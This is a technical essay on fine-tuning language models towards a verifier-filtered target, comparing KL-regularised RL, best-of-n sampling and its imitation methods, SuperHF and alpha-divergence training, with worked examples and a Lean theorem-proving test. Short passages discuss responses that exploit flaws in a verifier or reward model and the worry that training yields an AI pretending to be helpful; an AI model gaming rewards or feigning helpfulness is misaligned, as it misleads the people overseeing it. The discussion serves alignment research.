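No distribution with pass rate μ can be closer to the base model than this. When A1 is 0.5, the minimum KL divergence from the base model is 0.368 nats for a pass rate of 0.9, 0.637 for 0.99, and 0.693 for 1. The divergence is finite at a pass rate of 1, even though β has to shrink to zero to reach that rate.

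Since β, μ and the KL divergence from the base model determine one another once A1 is known, a developer can fix any of them. The first paper to apply RL from human feedback to language models fixed the KL divergence. RLHF Book explains that after each update, a controller raised β if the measured KL was above a chosen target and lowered it if the KL was below. The rule limited each adjustment to 2%. Runs with different random seeds ended up at about the same distance from the base model, which made them comparable.

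### The base model as a prior

The filtered distribution is also what Bayes' rule gives for the probability of a response, given that it passed:

P(y | pass) = P(pass | y) P(y) / P(pass) = v(y) a(y) / A1.

The base model is the prior, the verifier's result is the evidence, and p* is the posterior. Korbak and colleagues extend this reading to any reward, with exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence and the tilted distribution as the posterior. A larger β weakens the evidence. At β = 0.455, a pass multiplies the odds by 9, the same update as approval from an unreliable checker that approves 90% of good responses and 10% of bad ones.

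In this reading, β has to go to zero because responses are scored 0 and 1. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) suggests using the logarithm of a probability as the reward instead. If s(y) is the probability that a response has some desired property and the reward is log s(y), then at β = 1 the tilted distribution is a(y) s(y)/Z, which is the base model conditioned on having the property. With an error-free verifier, s(y) is either 1 or 0, so the reward is 0 for a pass and minus infinity for a fail, and the optimum is exactly p*. This reward doesn't work for ordinary RL, because any policy with any chance of failing has an expected reward of minus infinity, but scores of 0 and 1 with a small β are a workable substitute.

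Statisticians often cannot represent a posterior exactly. One standard remedy, variational inference, is to search a manageable family of distributions for the member closest to it. Korbak and colleagues show that KL-regularised RL does this. Its objective can be written as J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q, t), where q is the policy and t is the posterior. J can therefore never exceed β log Z, and raising J brings the policy closer to the posterior.

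The main practical benefit claimed is that a developer can first choose the distribution the model should have, then separately pick a method for approximating it. One method is training. Another is to leave the model unchanged and filter its outputs, discarding each failure and sampling again. This reproduces p* exactly but takes 1/A1 draws per response on average. Filtered fine-tuning tries to get the same distribution with a single draw per response.

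Treating the choice of target and its approximation as separate problems makes failures easier to diagnose. If responses that pass the filter are bad, the developer chose the wrong target, and more training will not fix it. If the filtered samples are good but the fine-tuned model is worse, the problem is in the approximation. The developer can distinguish these cases with little effort by inspecting filtered samples before training. In the usual recipe, the target is just "good completions", so a disappointing result could come from either problem.

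The idea predates the current interest in verifiers. Both Dymetman and Korbak and colleagues trace it to Khalifa and colleagues (2021), whose method, Generative Distributional Control, specifies a target distribution and then trains a model towards it. For a chatbot that must never swear, the target gives zero probability to any text with a swear word and keeps the relative probabilities of all other text unchanged, as p* does. The method minimises a forward KL divergence, which is not equivalent to RL, but Korbak and colleagues report results comparable to those of KL-regularised RL.

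From this they argue that RL is the wrong framework for fine-tuning. Their reasoning is that RL without a KL term degenerates and matching a target works without RL, so the matching must explain the success. Later work weakens the first premise. Liu and colleagues trained with the KL penalty set to zero, and Shah and colleagues found a task on which having no penalty worked best. In the argument's defense, short runs and clipped updates may keep a policy near its starting point even without the penalty. But the derivation of the tilted distribution relies on the explicit penalty, so the proof does not cover these other limits.

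Korbak and colleagues also concede that their account gives little help with choosing settings such as β, and that it did not explain the known pattern that expected reward during training grows roughly in proportion to the square root of KL(policy, base model). For a pass-or-fail reward and small updates, the KL formula above produces this pattern. With A1 at 0.5, raising the pass rate to 0.55 requires a KL of 0.005 nats and raising it to 0.60 requires 0.020, so doubling the gain quadruples the KL. The pattern must eventually break down because the pass rate cannot exceed 1.

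### The dispute over closeness to the base model

p* is the closest always-passing distribution to the starting model, but this doesn't show that closeness is desirable. Lambert gives the practitioners' reason for a KL penalty, which is that developers would like to keep the starting model's style. In an online summary of his paper, Korbak made the stronger claim that KL penalties "aren't a hack" because they have a principled justification, but several readers disagreed.

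One commenter accepted the distinction between the target and its approximation but thought the target was wrong. The commenter argued that in practice a model should often end up with zero entropy, because the best action is not random. A developer who wants ten different answers should put that in the reward, for instance by scoring each attempt on whether it solves the problem given that the earlier attempts failed. To the commenter, staying near the original distribution felt like "more of a hack" than changing the reward. The commenter still thought the penalty was useful during training, because it keeps the policy exploring and slows its changes enough for developers to update the reward model.

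Another commenter wanted the result to be a conditional distribution of the original model. If people can never give reliable feedback on complex questions, staying close to existing data helps prevent the policy from exploiting errors in the feedback. If the model is meant to predict the world, staying close to that data is also part of the goal, because the reward then only selects which prediction to extract.

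Korbak replied to the first commenter that human text may already be close to what people want, so training only has to adjust it slightly. The reward model then has to be accurate only on text similar to the original, which is much easier than being accurate everywhere. He also suggested that much of the disagreement depends on whether one wants the model to make decisions or to represent a distribution over text. Another commenter objected that the argument had assumed, without showing, that collapsing onto the best output is bad.

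For a single prompt with an error-free verifier, the critics are right. A model that always answers y2 has a pass rate of 1 and a pass@k of 1 for every k, just like p*, so the verifier's results don't favour either. The numbers 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36 record how often the base model gave each answer, and y2 may be no better than y1. If the base model usually writes correct but unreadable programs, most samples from p* will also be unreadable.

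The argument for staying close to the base model has to rest on what the verifier doesn't check. The filtered distribution helps here because it multiplies the probability of any response by at most 1/A1. If half of all samples pass, an answer that exploits a flaw in the verifier rises from a base probability of 0.001 to only 0.002, whereas maximizing expected reward alone could raise it to 1. The protection is weaker on hard prompts. If A1 is 0.002, the same answer makes up half of p*.

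Staying close to the base model gives less protection when the reward has no upper limit. The paper *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur in the learned reward. If they are extremely rare (light-tailed error), optimal policies under a loose KL penalty can still achieve arbitrarily high real utility. If they are more common (heavy-tailed error), some policies obtain arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. A pass-or-fail reward rules out arbitrarily high scores, though it can still pass bad samples or fail good ones.

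The argument about human text also applies less directly to current pipelines than it did in 2022. According to Lambert, the model used in the penalty is usually an instruction-tuned one, and sometimes an earlier RL checkpoint. This prior has already been fine-tuned, so its proportions reflect developers' past choices as well as human writing.

### Fine-tuning as conditioning

Hubinger and colleagues develop the view that the fine-tuned model should be a conditional of the original model. They treat a pre-trained model as a predictor of text that the world might produce. A prompt conditions it on a specific piece of text. A reward can condition it on producing text that meets a description, which a prompt can't easily do. Their RLHF conditioning hypothesis is that RL from human feedback works this way. They worry that training might instead turn the predictor into something else, such as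 an agent with its own goals. A conditioned predictor would be easier to reason about, and they see Korbak and colleagues' result, if it holds in practice, as support for the hypothesis.

Their simplest example is a reward of 1 if a camera image contains a cat and 0 if it does not. They say that maximising this reward is equivalent to conditioning on a cat, but this holds only with a KL penalty, in the limit of small β, or with a filter whose output distribution the model fits exactly. Otherwise, the tie described earlier remains. A model that always produces the same picture of the same cat also gets the maximum reward, but it does not match the original model conditioned on the image containing a cat.

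Conditioning on an outcome also raises the share of whatever makes that outcome more likely. Suppose a model reasons carefully on 30% of its attempts at a problem and guesses on the other 70%, and that careful attempts pass 90% of the time and guesses 20%. The overall pass rate is 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41, and careful attempts make up 0.27/0.41, or 66%, of those that pass. Filtering more than doubles the share of careful attempts, even though the verifier checks only the final answer. The remaining 34% of passing attempts are lucky guesses.

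The same calculation works for every token:

p*(next token | text so far) = a(next token | text so far) × (pass rate after the token) / (pass rate before it),

where both pass rates are those of the base model continuing from that point. To match p* exactly, the fine-tuned model's probability for each token has to reflect how that token changes the chance of eventually passing. This can be a demanding function to learn, and it is one reason why the target may lie outside what a given model can represent.

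Even an exact fit on the training prompts doesn't determine what the model has learned for other prompts. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a reward for helpfulness, which could produce the conditional "this is a very helpful AI" or "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". Both conditionals predict the same highly rated answers. The base model's probabilities determine how much weight each one gets, but a developer can't work out those weights from the responses, and the two could behave very differently on a prompt where an AI pretending to be helpful would answer differently from a helpful one.

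Hubinger and colleagues are cautious about how far real training follows the theory. They note that RL often causes mode collapse, which exact conditioning would not, and that this might indicate other departures from conditioning. But they also cite experiments in which an explicit KL penalty gained no more true reward than stopping training at the same KL distance, and take this as a hint that the exact form of the penalty may not matter much. They acknowledge that this evidence is about how much reward a policy gets, while the hypothesis is about how it generalises.

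Hubinger and colleagues also worry that training on filtered samples could push the model towards predicting what an AI would write. Ordinary fine-tuning data, like pre-training data, records text from the world, whereas a model writes the filtered samples. The researchers expect fine-tuning on high-reward samples to behave essentially like the RL update, so they extend their doubts about RL to filtered fine-tuning.

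## Keeping the best of several samples

A verifier checks each response by itself, while RAFT keeps the best response in a group, a rule known as best-of-n. Some developers use best-of-n without training, by sampling n responses to every user prompt and returning the best one.

The two rules differ most when every sample is bad, because best-of-n still keeps one. If the base model answers a prompt correctly 1% of the time, about 96% of the training examples that best-of-4 keeps for that prompt are wrong, because all four samples in the group were wrong. Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, so it treats an excellent response the same as one that was just the least bad in its group.

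### The distribution of the winner

Let F(y) be the probability that a single base-model sample has a reward no higher than y's, and let F⁻(y) be the probability that its reward is strictly lower. The winner's reward is no higher than y's only if all n samples meet that condition, which has probability F(y)^n. If no two responses share a reward, it follows that

best-of-n probability of y = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n.

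*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives this formula. Because F(y) and F⁻(y) differ by a(y), the result is close to n F(y)^(n−1) a(y) when each response is very unlikely. With n = 4, selection multiplies the probability of a top-ranked response by 4 and that of a median response by 0.5. Selection never multiplies a probability by more than n, whereas a pass-or-fail filter can multiply one by up to 1/A1.

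The KL divergence from the base model follows from the same approximation. Write u for F(y), the response's rank as a fraction between 0 and 1. Under the base model u is uniform, and for the winner it has density n u^(n−1). Therefore

KL(best-of-n, base model) = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u for the winner) = log n − (n − 1)/n,

because that average is −1/n. The formula gives 0.636 nats for n = 4, 1.835 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000.

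### Why the KL formula is an upper bound

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula, which several papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the KL. The derivation treats every value of u as a different response, but tied responses share a range of values, and a single response with a large probability also covers a range. Selection can't favour one part of such a range over another, so with random tie-breaking, everything in the range gets the same multiplier, the average of n u^(n−1) over it. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) gives a short proof that this averaging can only lower the KL, because x log x is convex.

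The five-response example has two ranges, one for the failing half of the base model's probability and one for the passing half. With n = 4 and random tie-breaking:

| Response | Verifier | Base probability | Best-of-4 probability | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | pass | 0.10 | 0.1875 | 1.875 |
| y2 | pass | 0.22 | 0.4125 | 1.875 |
| y3 | pass | 0.18 | 0.3375 | 1.875 |
| y4 | fail | 0.25 | 0.03125 | 0.125 |
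| y5 | fail | 0.25 | 0.03125 | 0.125 |

The pass rate is 1 − 0.5^4 = 93.75%, and the divergence is

0.9375 log 1.875 + 0.0625 log 0.125 = 0.46 nats,

against a bound of 0.64. The gap widens as n grows. The true KL here can never exceed log 2, or 0.693, while the formula has no limit. Beirami and colleagues make the same point with a model that has just two equally likely outputs.

For long responses without ties, the formula is usually accurate. If no response has a probability above δ, the gap is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is less than 0.0005 nats for n = 16 and δ of one in a million. The formula is less accurate for short factual answers. Beirami and colleagues tested Gemma 9B on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" and found that the formula was still loose at n of about 20. Published charts that plot reward against this formula therefore overstate the KL divergence of best-of-n.

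### Pass-or-fail rewards

With a verifier as the reward, best-of-n introduces no new kind of target. Every passing response gets the same multiplier, and so does every failing one, which is the defining property of the tilted distributions for a pass-or-fail reward. Best-of-n is the member of that family with pass rate

μ = 1 − (1 − A1)^n,

which is also the base model's pass@n. In the example, n = 4 corresponds exactly to KL-regularised RL with β = 0.37. As n grows, the distribution approaches the filtered distribution p*.

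The matching β depends on the prompt, however. For n = 4:

| Base pass rate A1 | Pass rate of best-of-4 | Matching β | KL from base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.039 | 0.71 | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 0.344 | 0.64 | 0.217 |
| 0.5 | 0.938 | 0.37 | 0.459 |
| 0.9 | 0.9999 | 0.14 | 0.105 |

A fixed β multiplies the odds of passing by the same factor on every prompt, but best-of-4 multiplies them by about 4 on the hardest prompt in the table and about 1,100 on the easiest. Reaching a 90% pass rate on the hardest prompt would take 230 samples.

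These results assume that ties are broken at random, or that the first passing sample drawn is kept, which has the same effect. With a fixed preference among tied responses, such as for shorter ones, the best-of-n distribution is no longer in the tilted family. If ties in the example always go to the lower-numbered response among y1, y2 and y3, and to y5 over y4, the KL rises by 0.15 nats to 0.61, while the pass rate stays at 93.75%.

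### Graded rewards

For graded rewards, Gui and colleagues ask which policy wins most often against the base model at a given KL divergence from it. A response y beats a base-model sample with probability F(y), so the win rate is the policy's average F(y). Maximising the win rate at a fixed KL is ordinary KL-regularised RL with F as the reward, and the best policy is proportional to a(y) exp(c F(y)), where a(y) is the base model's probability of y and c is a constant.

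Best-of-n is proportional to a(y) F(y)^(n−1). This equals a(y) exp((n − 1) log F(y)), so best-of-n is a tilted distribution with log F as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1). For highly ranked responses, F is near 1 and log F is almost equal to F − 1, so the two policies weight them almost identically. Gui and colleagues prove that the best-of-n win rate is n/(n + 1) and is always within one percentage point of the maximum.

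Beirami and colleagues analyse the natural alternative of sampling until a response reaches a fixed score. This is filtering with a pass mark on a graded reward. If a fraction w of base samples reach the mark, the KL is log(1/w) and the win rate is 1 − w/2. These formulas allow a comparison at equal KL.

| n | KL | Best-of-n win rate | Highest possible | Pass mark at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
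| 2 | 0.193 | 66.7% | 67.6% | 58.8% |
| 4 | 0.636 | 80.0% | 80.4% | 73.5% |
| 16 | 1.835 | 94.1% | 94.1% | 92.0% |

The pass mark does worse because it accepts a response that barely qualifies as readily as the best one available. But it needs fewer samples, an average of 6.3 to match the KL of best-of-16. A pass mark that takes 16 samples on average wins 96.9% of the time, at a higher KL. Beirami and colleagues conclude that best-of-n is better when KL is the scarce resource and the pass mark is better when computation is.

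The near-optimality theorem assumes continuous rewards without ties, and it only concerns win rate, which counts a narrow win the same as a large one. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that win rate is the wrong goal when the reward has a meaningful scale, such as profit or an error count.

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, do work with expected reward. They show that best-of-n and the optimal KL-constrained policy become equivalent as responses get longer. Their proof requires a memoryless model, which draws each token independently of the earlier ones, and a reward that adds up over tokens. No useful language model is memoryless, so the theorem helps explain why the two methods might behave alike but doesn't guarantee that they will. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) studies models whose tokens depend on earlier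 ones.

In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh and Nitsure show that the gain in reward over the base model grows at most in proportion to the square root of the KL. This holds if the base model's rewards have sub-gaussian tails, meaning that extreme values are about as rare as under a normal distribution, or rarer. Since the KL of best-of-n grows only with log n, each doubling of the sample count tends to add less reward than the last.

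These results take the reward as given. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) studies selection with an imperfect learned reward and measures success by the true reward. Its guarantee requires n to be at least proportional to a coverage coefficient, which measures how much more often a comparison policy gives its responses than the base model does. If the comparison policy is p*, the coefficient is 1/A1, so hard prompts again need many samples. Even with a well-chosen n, the best bound on best-of-n's shortfall in true reward shrinks only as ε^(2/3), where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error, so reducing ε eightfold reduces the bound only fourfold. More samples also make it more likely that the selected response is one the reward model scores too highly. Best-of-n can therefore be clearly suboptimal for the true reward even when it is almost optimal for the learned one. The paper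 also develops selection rules with stronger regularisation.

### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

To avoid drawing n responses for every user, a developer can train a model whose single samples follow the best-of-n distribution.

SFT on the winners is the obvious method, which RAFT uses in each round. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, its loss is lowest when the policy equals the best-of-n distribution. In experiments, however, Gui and colleagues found only marginal improvement over the starting model with n = 8. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024), Amini, Vieira and colleagues tried n from 10 to 600 on a smaller model and found that SFT moved the policy too far from the base model for the reward it gained. The two failures look different, but the studies used different models, tasks and values of n.

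BoNBoN, the method of Gui and colleagues, also trains on the losers. If the policy were exactly best-of-n, then the log-probability ratio between the best and worst of n samples would exceed the base model's ratio by a known average amount:

(n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)).

For n = 8 this is 18.15. BoNBoN penalises the squared difference between the policy's actual excess and this number, which needs no tuning because it comes from the best-of-n formula. On its own, the penalty constrains only the ratio, so training can reduce the probability of both responses as long as the loser's falls faster. In practice the lost probability tended to go to very long responses. BoNBoN therefore adds the SFT loss on winners, with a weight of 0.005 against 0.995 for the penalty, which makes the two terms contribute about equally.

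Gui and colleagues tested this on Pythia-2.8b, using single-turn dialogue and summaries of forum posts. BoNBoN had a better trade-off between win rate and drift than SFT on winners, DPO or IPO, a relative of DPO. DPO and IPO could reach similar win rates, but doing so nearly doubled their average response length. Estimated KL did not capture these changes in length well, so KL alone may be a poor measure of drift. The same off-the-shelf reward model ranked the training samples and scored the results, so the experiment shows how well BoNBoN optimises that reward model, not whether people would prefer its answers.

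Amini and colleagues instead minimise the reverse divergence, KL(policy, best-of-n), with PPO. They call the method variational best-of-n, or vBoN. A lower bound on their objective shows what it rewards:

(n − 1) × (average of log F⁻(y) under the policy) − KL(policy, base model).

This is KL-regularised RL with the logarithm of a response's rank as the reward, in line with the tilted form of best-of-n above. Here n is only a setting in a formula, so increasing it requires no more samples. Developers still need to estimate F⁻ by scoring some base-model samples for each prompt. In a statistical test on 5,000 prompts, there was no detectable difference between estimates from 250 samples and from 600 for any prompt, and training with only 32 samples remained competitive.

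In their first experiment, they trained a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews, running each method roughly 30 times at different regularisation strengths. They counted the runs on the Pareto front, which are those that no other run beat on both reward and KL.

| Method | Share of front, win rate against KL | Share of front, average reward against KL |
|---|---|---|
| vBoN | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
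| PPO with a KL penalty | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

A method can account for half of the front while beating the others by tiny margins, so its share doesn't measure the size of its advantage. But DPO's drop between the columns shows how much the ranking depends on whether one counts wins or averages rewards.

In a second experiment, on summaries with Pythia-2.8B and n = 100, vBoN clearly beat PPO at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5 and roughly tied with it at 0.75 and 1. A separate, larger reward model scored the summaries. BoNBoN was competitive only at the two lower temperatures. Actual best-of-100 sampling beat every trained model, so the imitation was incomplete. PPO may also have been under a tighter constraint than vBoN. Amini and colleagues treat β = 0.05 as equivalent to n = 100, but the formula they use elsewhere, n = 1/β + 1, gives n = 21. However, the two rewards have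 different scales, and no exact match exists.

Each paper reports that its own method works best, and BoNBoN ranks first in one and near last in the other. In both, plain SFT on the winning samples reproduces best-of-n poorly, even though the best-of-n distribution minimizes its loss.

### Filtered training with a KL term

SuperHF keeps the supervised loss and adds a penalty for leaving the base model. Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, repeatedly sample a batch of responses, for example 16, keep the highest-scoring ones, and take a training step on

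KL(kept samples, policy) + β KL(base model, policy).

Because both terms are forward KL divergences, the best policy for a fixed distribution s of kept samples is the mixture (s + βa)/(1 + β) rather than a tilted distribution. If s is p* in the five-response example and β = 0.35, a perfectly fitted policy passes 87% of the time and fails 13%. The base model's behavior, good and bad, keeps a fixed share of the probability. Mukobi and colleagues call their update a heuristic version of Bayesian inference, which is a fair description.

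Mukobi and colleagues compared SuperHF with PPO on models derived from LLaMA-7B. Across hyperparameter sweeps, 37% of the PPO runs diverged and only 15.0% increased the reward. None of the SuperHF runs diverged, and 85.4% increased the reward. These figures reflect how hard PPO was to tune more than how well it can work. They spent months tuning PPO, and with the best settings fixed, the two methods were about equally stable across 20 random seeds. Starting from an instruction-tuned model, SuperHF still reached a higher reward than PPO on held-out prompts, scored by a reward model that neither method had trained against.

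Without the KL term, SuperHF reached its highest rewards by giving nearly the same response to everything. With β = 0.35, responses stayed about as varied as the base model's, and rewards were only slightly lower. On a multiple-choice benchmark, SuperHF had a calibration error of 0.0050, compared with 0.0102 for PPO and 0.0081 for the instruction-tuned starting model. Training took about six times as long as with PPO because each step needs many more samples.

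## Fitting the model to the accepted samples

Samples that pass the filter follow the filtered distribution p*, and filtered fine-tuning runs SFT on them. With enough samples, the loss for a policy q is

loss = −Σ p*(y) log q(y)

= KL(p*, q) + H(p*).

This is the usual identity for SFT with p* in place of the data, so filtered fine-tuning is a forward-KL fit to p*. In the five-response example, the base model has a loss of 1.744 nats. The minimum possible loss is H(p*), which is 1.051 nats, and only a model equal to p* reaches it.

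*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher et al., 2025) derives the same result from the gradients. Its two gradients differ only by a factor of 1/A1, which is harmless for a single prompt but varies between prompts. A developer who keeps every passing sample gets 90 times as many examples from a prompt with a pass rate of 0.9 as from one with a pass rate of 0.01. Training then minimises a sum of forward KLs weighted by each prompt's pass rate. Keeping the same number of samples per prompt removes this weighting. The weighting makes no difference if the model can match p* on every prompt, but otherwise it favours easy prompts.

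Real training sets are finite, so they may contain no examples of a rare correct answer. With four samples from the base model in the example, y2 appears at least once 63% of the time and y1 only 34%. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, call this selection bias and prove a version of it for RL with rewards estimated from base-model samples. They also describe a "reinforcement bias", in which correct responses gain probability in proportion to what they had before. Going from the base model to p* adds 0.22 to y2 and only 0.10 to y1, but the ratio between them stays the same. So does the paper's measure of diversity among correct answers, which means that of the two biases, only selection bias reduces diversity by that measure.

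### Why RL needs a different target

RL with a KL penalty minimises a reverse KL, but reverse KL doesn't work with p* as the target. The divergence KL(q, p*) contains a term q(y) log(q(y)/p*(y)) for every response. For a failing response p*(y) is zero, so the term is infinite unless q(y) is also zero. Standard language models give every token some probability at every step, and therefore every failing response some probability. A model that fails once in a million attempts and one that fails every time both get an infinite score. Forward KL avoids the problem because it weights each response by p*(y), which is zero for failing responses.

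KL-regularised RL aims at the tilted distribution instead, in which failing responses keep some probability. This target approaches p* as β shrinks, but Dymetman shows that policies closer to p* do not necessarily score better along the way. For two policies q and q′ with objective J,

J(q′) − J(q) = (difference in pass rate) − β × (difference in KL from the base model).

At small β, even a slight advantage in pass rate outweighs a large difference in KL. Dymetman gives two policies for the five-response example:

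| | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 | y5 | Pass rate | KL(p*, policy) | KL(policy, base model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.186 | 0.409 | 0.335 | 0.028 | 0.042 | 0.93 | 0.073 | 0.441 |
| Policy B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.912 | 1.223 |

Policy A has nearly the right proportions among passing answers, while policy B almost always answers y3. A has a much lower forward KL, but B scores higher on the RL objective when β is below 0.064. The choice between them matters only if the model cannot represent p*, because p* outscores both at small β.

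### When the model cannot represent the target

Dymetman tests misspecification on a problem small enough to compute exactly. The vocabulary has three tokens and every response is three tokens long, so there are 27 possible sequences. A sequence passes the verifier if its first and last tokens match, which makes nine sequences valid. In the base model, each token's probability depends on all the earlier tokens, and about 35% of the model's samples pass.

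The policy is a bigram model, so its distribution over the next token depends only on the previous token. Which third token would pass depends on the first, so no setting of the model's parameters reproduces p*.

Dymetman first computed the best forward-KL fit, which filtered fine-tuning would reach with unlimited samples and perfect optimisation. Samples from this fit pass only about 39% of the time, because it matches how often each token follows the second token in valid sequences, which amounts to guessing the first token. If all 27 sequences were equally likely under the base model, the fit's samples would pass exactly a third of the time, the same as before training.

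He then ran gradient ascent on the KL-regularised objective, starting from the base model.

| β | Entropy | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The pass rate rises to nearly 1, but entropy falls to about 0.04, compared with about 2.0 for p*. The forward KL from p* reaches about 6.3, compared with 1.02 for the best fit. Dymetman repeated the experiment with eight random base models and found the same pattern. At β = 0.02, the RL policies passed 99.6% of the time on average, with a mean entropy of 0.23, while the forward-KL fits passed 43% of the time.

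Some of this loss is unavoidable with any training method if the bigram model must pass every time. Each possible second token must then follow only one first token, because otherwise the second token wouldn't determine which token to repeat. At most three of the nine valid sequences can therefore have nonzero probability, which limits entropy to log 3, or 1.10.

Misspecification does not explain the further drop from three sequences to one. A bigram model can always start and end with 0 and vary the middle token, which gives 000, 010 and 020. If the middle tokens appear in the base model's proportions, this policy passes every time and is closer to the base model than "always 000". It therefore has a higher RL objective at every positive β, but gradient ascent did not reach it.

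Dymetman reports that gradient descent from the base model collapsed at small β even when the policy could represent p*, because the strong early push towards passing concentrated the policy before it got near p*. Starting from a solution found at a moderate β reduced the collapse substantially. He calls this problem an optimisation gap, distinct from the misspecification gap, and doesn't pursue it.

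It is unclear how much of this applies to a large transformer. Dymetman cites proofs that some simple verifiers produce filtered distributions that no standard autoregressive model can match. But a transformer can attend to earlier tokens, so it would have no difficulty with this particular verifier. He describes collapse under misspecification as a qualitative prediction, not a formal guarantee.

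### Divergences between forward and reverse KL

A developer may want a compromise between a diverse model that often fails and a reliable one that repeats itself. Kruszewski and colleagues use the α-divergences, a family that connects the two directions of KL:

D(q, p*) = (1 − Σ q(y)^α p*(y)^(1−α)) / (α(1 − α)).

This becomes the forward KL as α approaches 0 and the reverse KL as α approaches 1. Unlike the reverse KL, it stays finite for every α below 1 even if q sometimes fails.

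The researchers also prove a formula that separates how often a policy passes from how it distributes its passing answers. If m is the policy's pass rate and q⁺ is the policy conditioned on passing, then

D(q, p*) = (1 − m^α)/(α(1 − α)) + m^α D(q⁺, p*).

For forward KL, this simplifies to KL(p*, q) = −log m + KL(p*, q⁺). In the bigram experiment, the best forward-KL fit has a total divergence of 1.02. The −log m term contributes 0.94 (m = 0.39), and wrong proportions among the valid sequences contribute about 0.08. The collapsed RL policy has almost no error from producing invalid sequences, but about 6.3 from lost diversity.

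As α approaches 1, the first term grows without limit, so the divergence ranks policies almost entirely by pass rate. Kruszewski and colleagues illustrate the change with a target of (0.5, 0, 0.5). Under forward KL, an almost uniform policy, (0.33, 0.34, 0.33), has a lower divergence from the target than the more concentrated (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), at 0.42 versus 0.57. At α = 0.5, the concentrated policy has the lower divergence, at 0.58 versus 0.75.

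Their training method, α-DPG, is a policy gradient that samples from the current policy. In place of the verifier's 0 or 1, each response gets the score

(p*(y)/q(y))^(1−α) − 1.

| Response | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes, four times as likely under p* as under q | 3 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Passes, a quarter as likely under p* as under q | −0.75 | −0.5 | −0.001 |
| Fails | −1 | −1 | −1 |

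At α = 0, the method rewards correct answers that the policy produces too rarely and lowers the probability of those it produces too often. At α = 0.999, all correct answers score about the same, so the method is almost identical to ordinary REINFORCE. The program also subtracts from each response's score the average score of the other responses to the same prompt.

Computing p*(y) requires its normalising constant A1, which is the base model's pass rate. Kruszewski and colleagues estimate A1 by averaging a(y)v(y)/q(y) over samples from the current policy, where v(y) is the verifier's result. Dividing by q(y) corrects for sampling from the current policy instead of the base model. They use four samples per problem and set a minimum of 0.0001 on the estimate. This estimate is crude, but calculating A1 in advance from 128 base-model samples showed no clear advantage.

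The ratio p*(y)/q(y) can be very large for a correct answer that the policy rarely gives, so the researchers cap the score at 10. Without a cap, training is unstable when α is about 0.5 or lower. The cap limits how strongly training can restore the rarest correct answers, so the α = 0 version only approximates a forward-KL fit.

### A test on Lean proofs

Kruszewski and colleagues tested α-DPG on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model with 7 billion parameters, and used 10,000 solvable problems, holding out 200 for testing. They trained with each method for 200 steps, using 512 proof attempts per step. Diversity is useful here because a developer can sample many proofs and needs only one to pass.

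The table gives scores on the held-out problems. The last column is the entropy of the lemmas and theorems that the proofs use.

| Method | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) | Entropy of premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3 | 86.5 | 4.14 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 | 2.60 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 | 3.94 |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7 | 86.0 | 3.23 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8 | 88.0 | 3.90 |
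| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.5 | 62.8 | 86.5 | 3.86 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 | 3.47 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 | 2.54 |

The results show the predicted trade-off between pass@1 and diversity. GRPO without a penalty is well ahead of the base model at one sample, but the base model overtakes it at about 16 samples. For one test problem, all 16 proofs sampled from the GRPO model were identical. Raising α in α-DPG increases single-sample accuracy but reduces coverage.

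The differences in pass@256 are small, however. The best α-DPG model solved 177 of the 200 test problems, compared with 173 for the base model, 175 for a version of GRPO that optimises pass@k directly, and 162 for GRPO without a penalty. The results are also noisy for neighbouring values of α. At 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97, pass@256 was 84.5%, 86.0% and 81.5%. The gap between GRPO and the low-α models is more convincing.

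GRPO with β = 0.1 is the hardest result to reconcile with the claim that the direction of the KL causes diversity loss, because its objective is a reverse KL, yet it scored within about a point of α = 0 on both measures. Neither method came close to its theoretical target. At β = 0.1, the tilted distribution has a pass rate above 99% even on problems where the base model passes 1% of the time, and p* always passes, but both trained models passed only about 61% of the time on new problems. The scores therefore reflect how training progressed and how well it generalised, as well as which distribution each method was meant to match.

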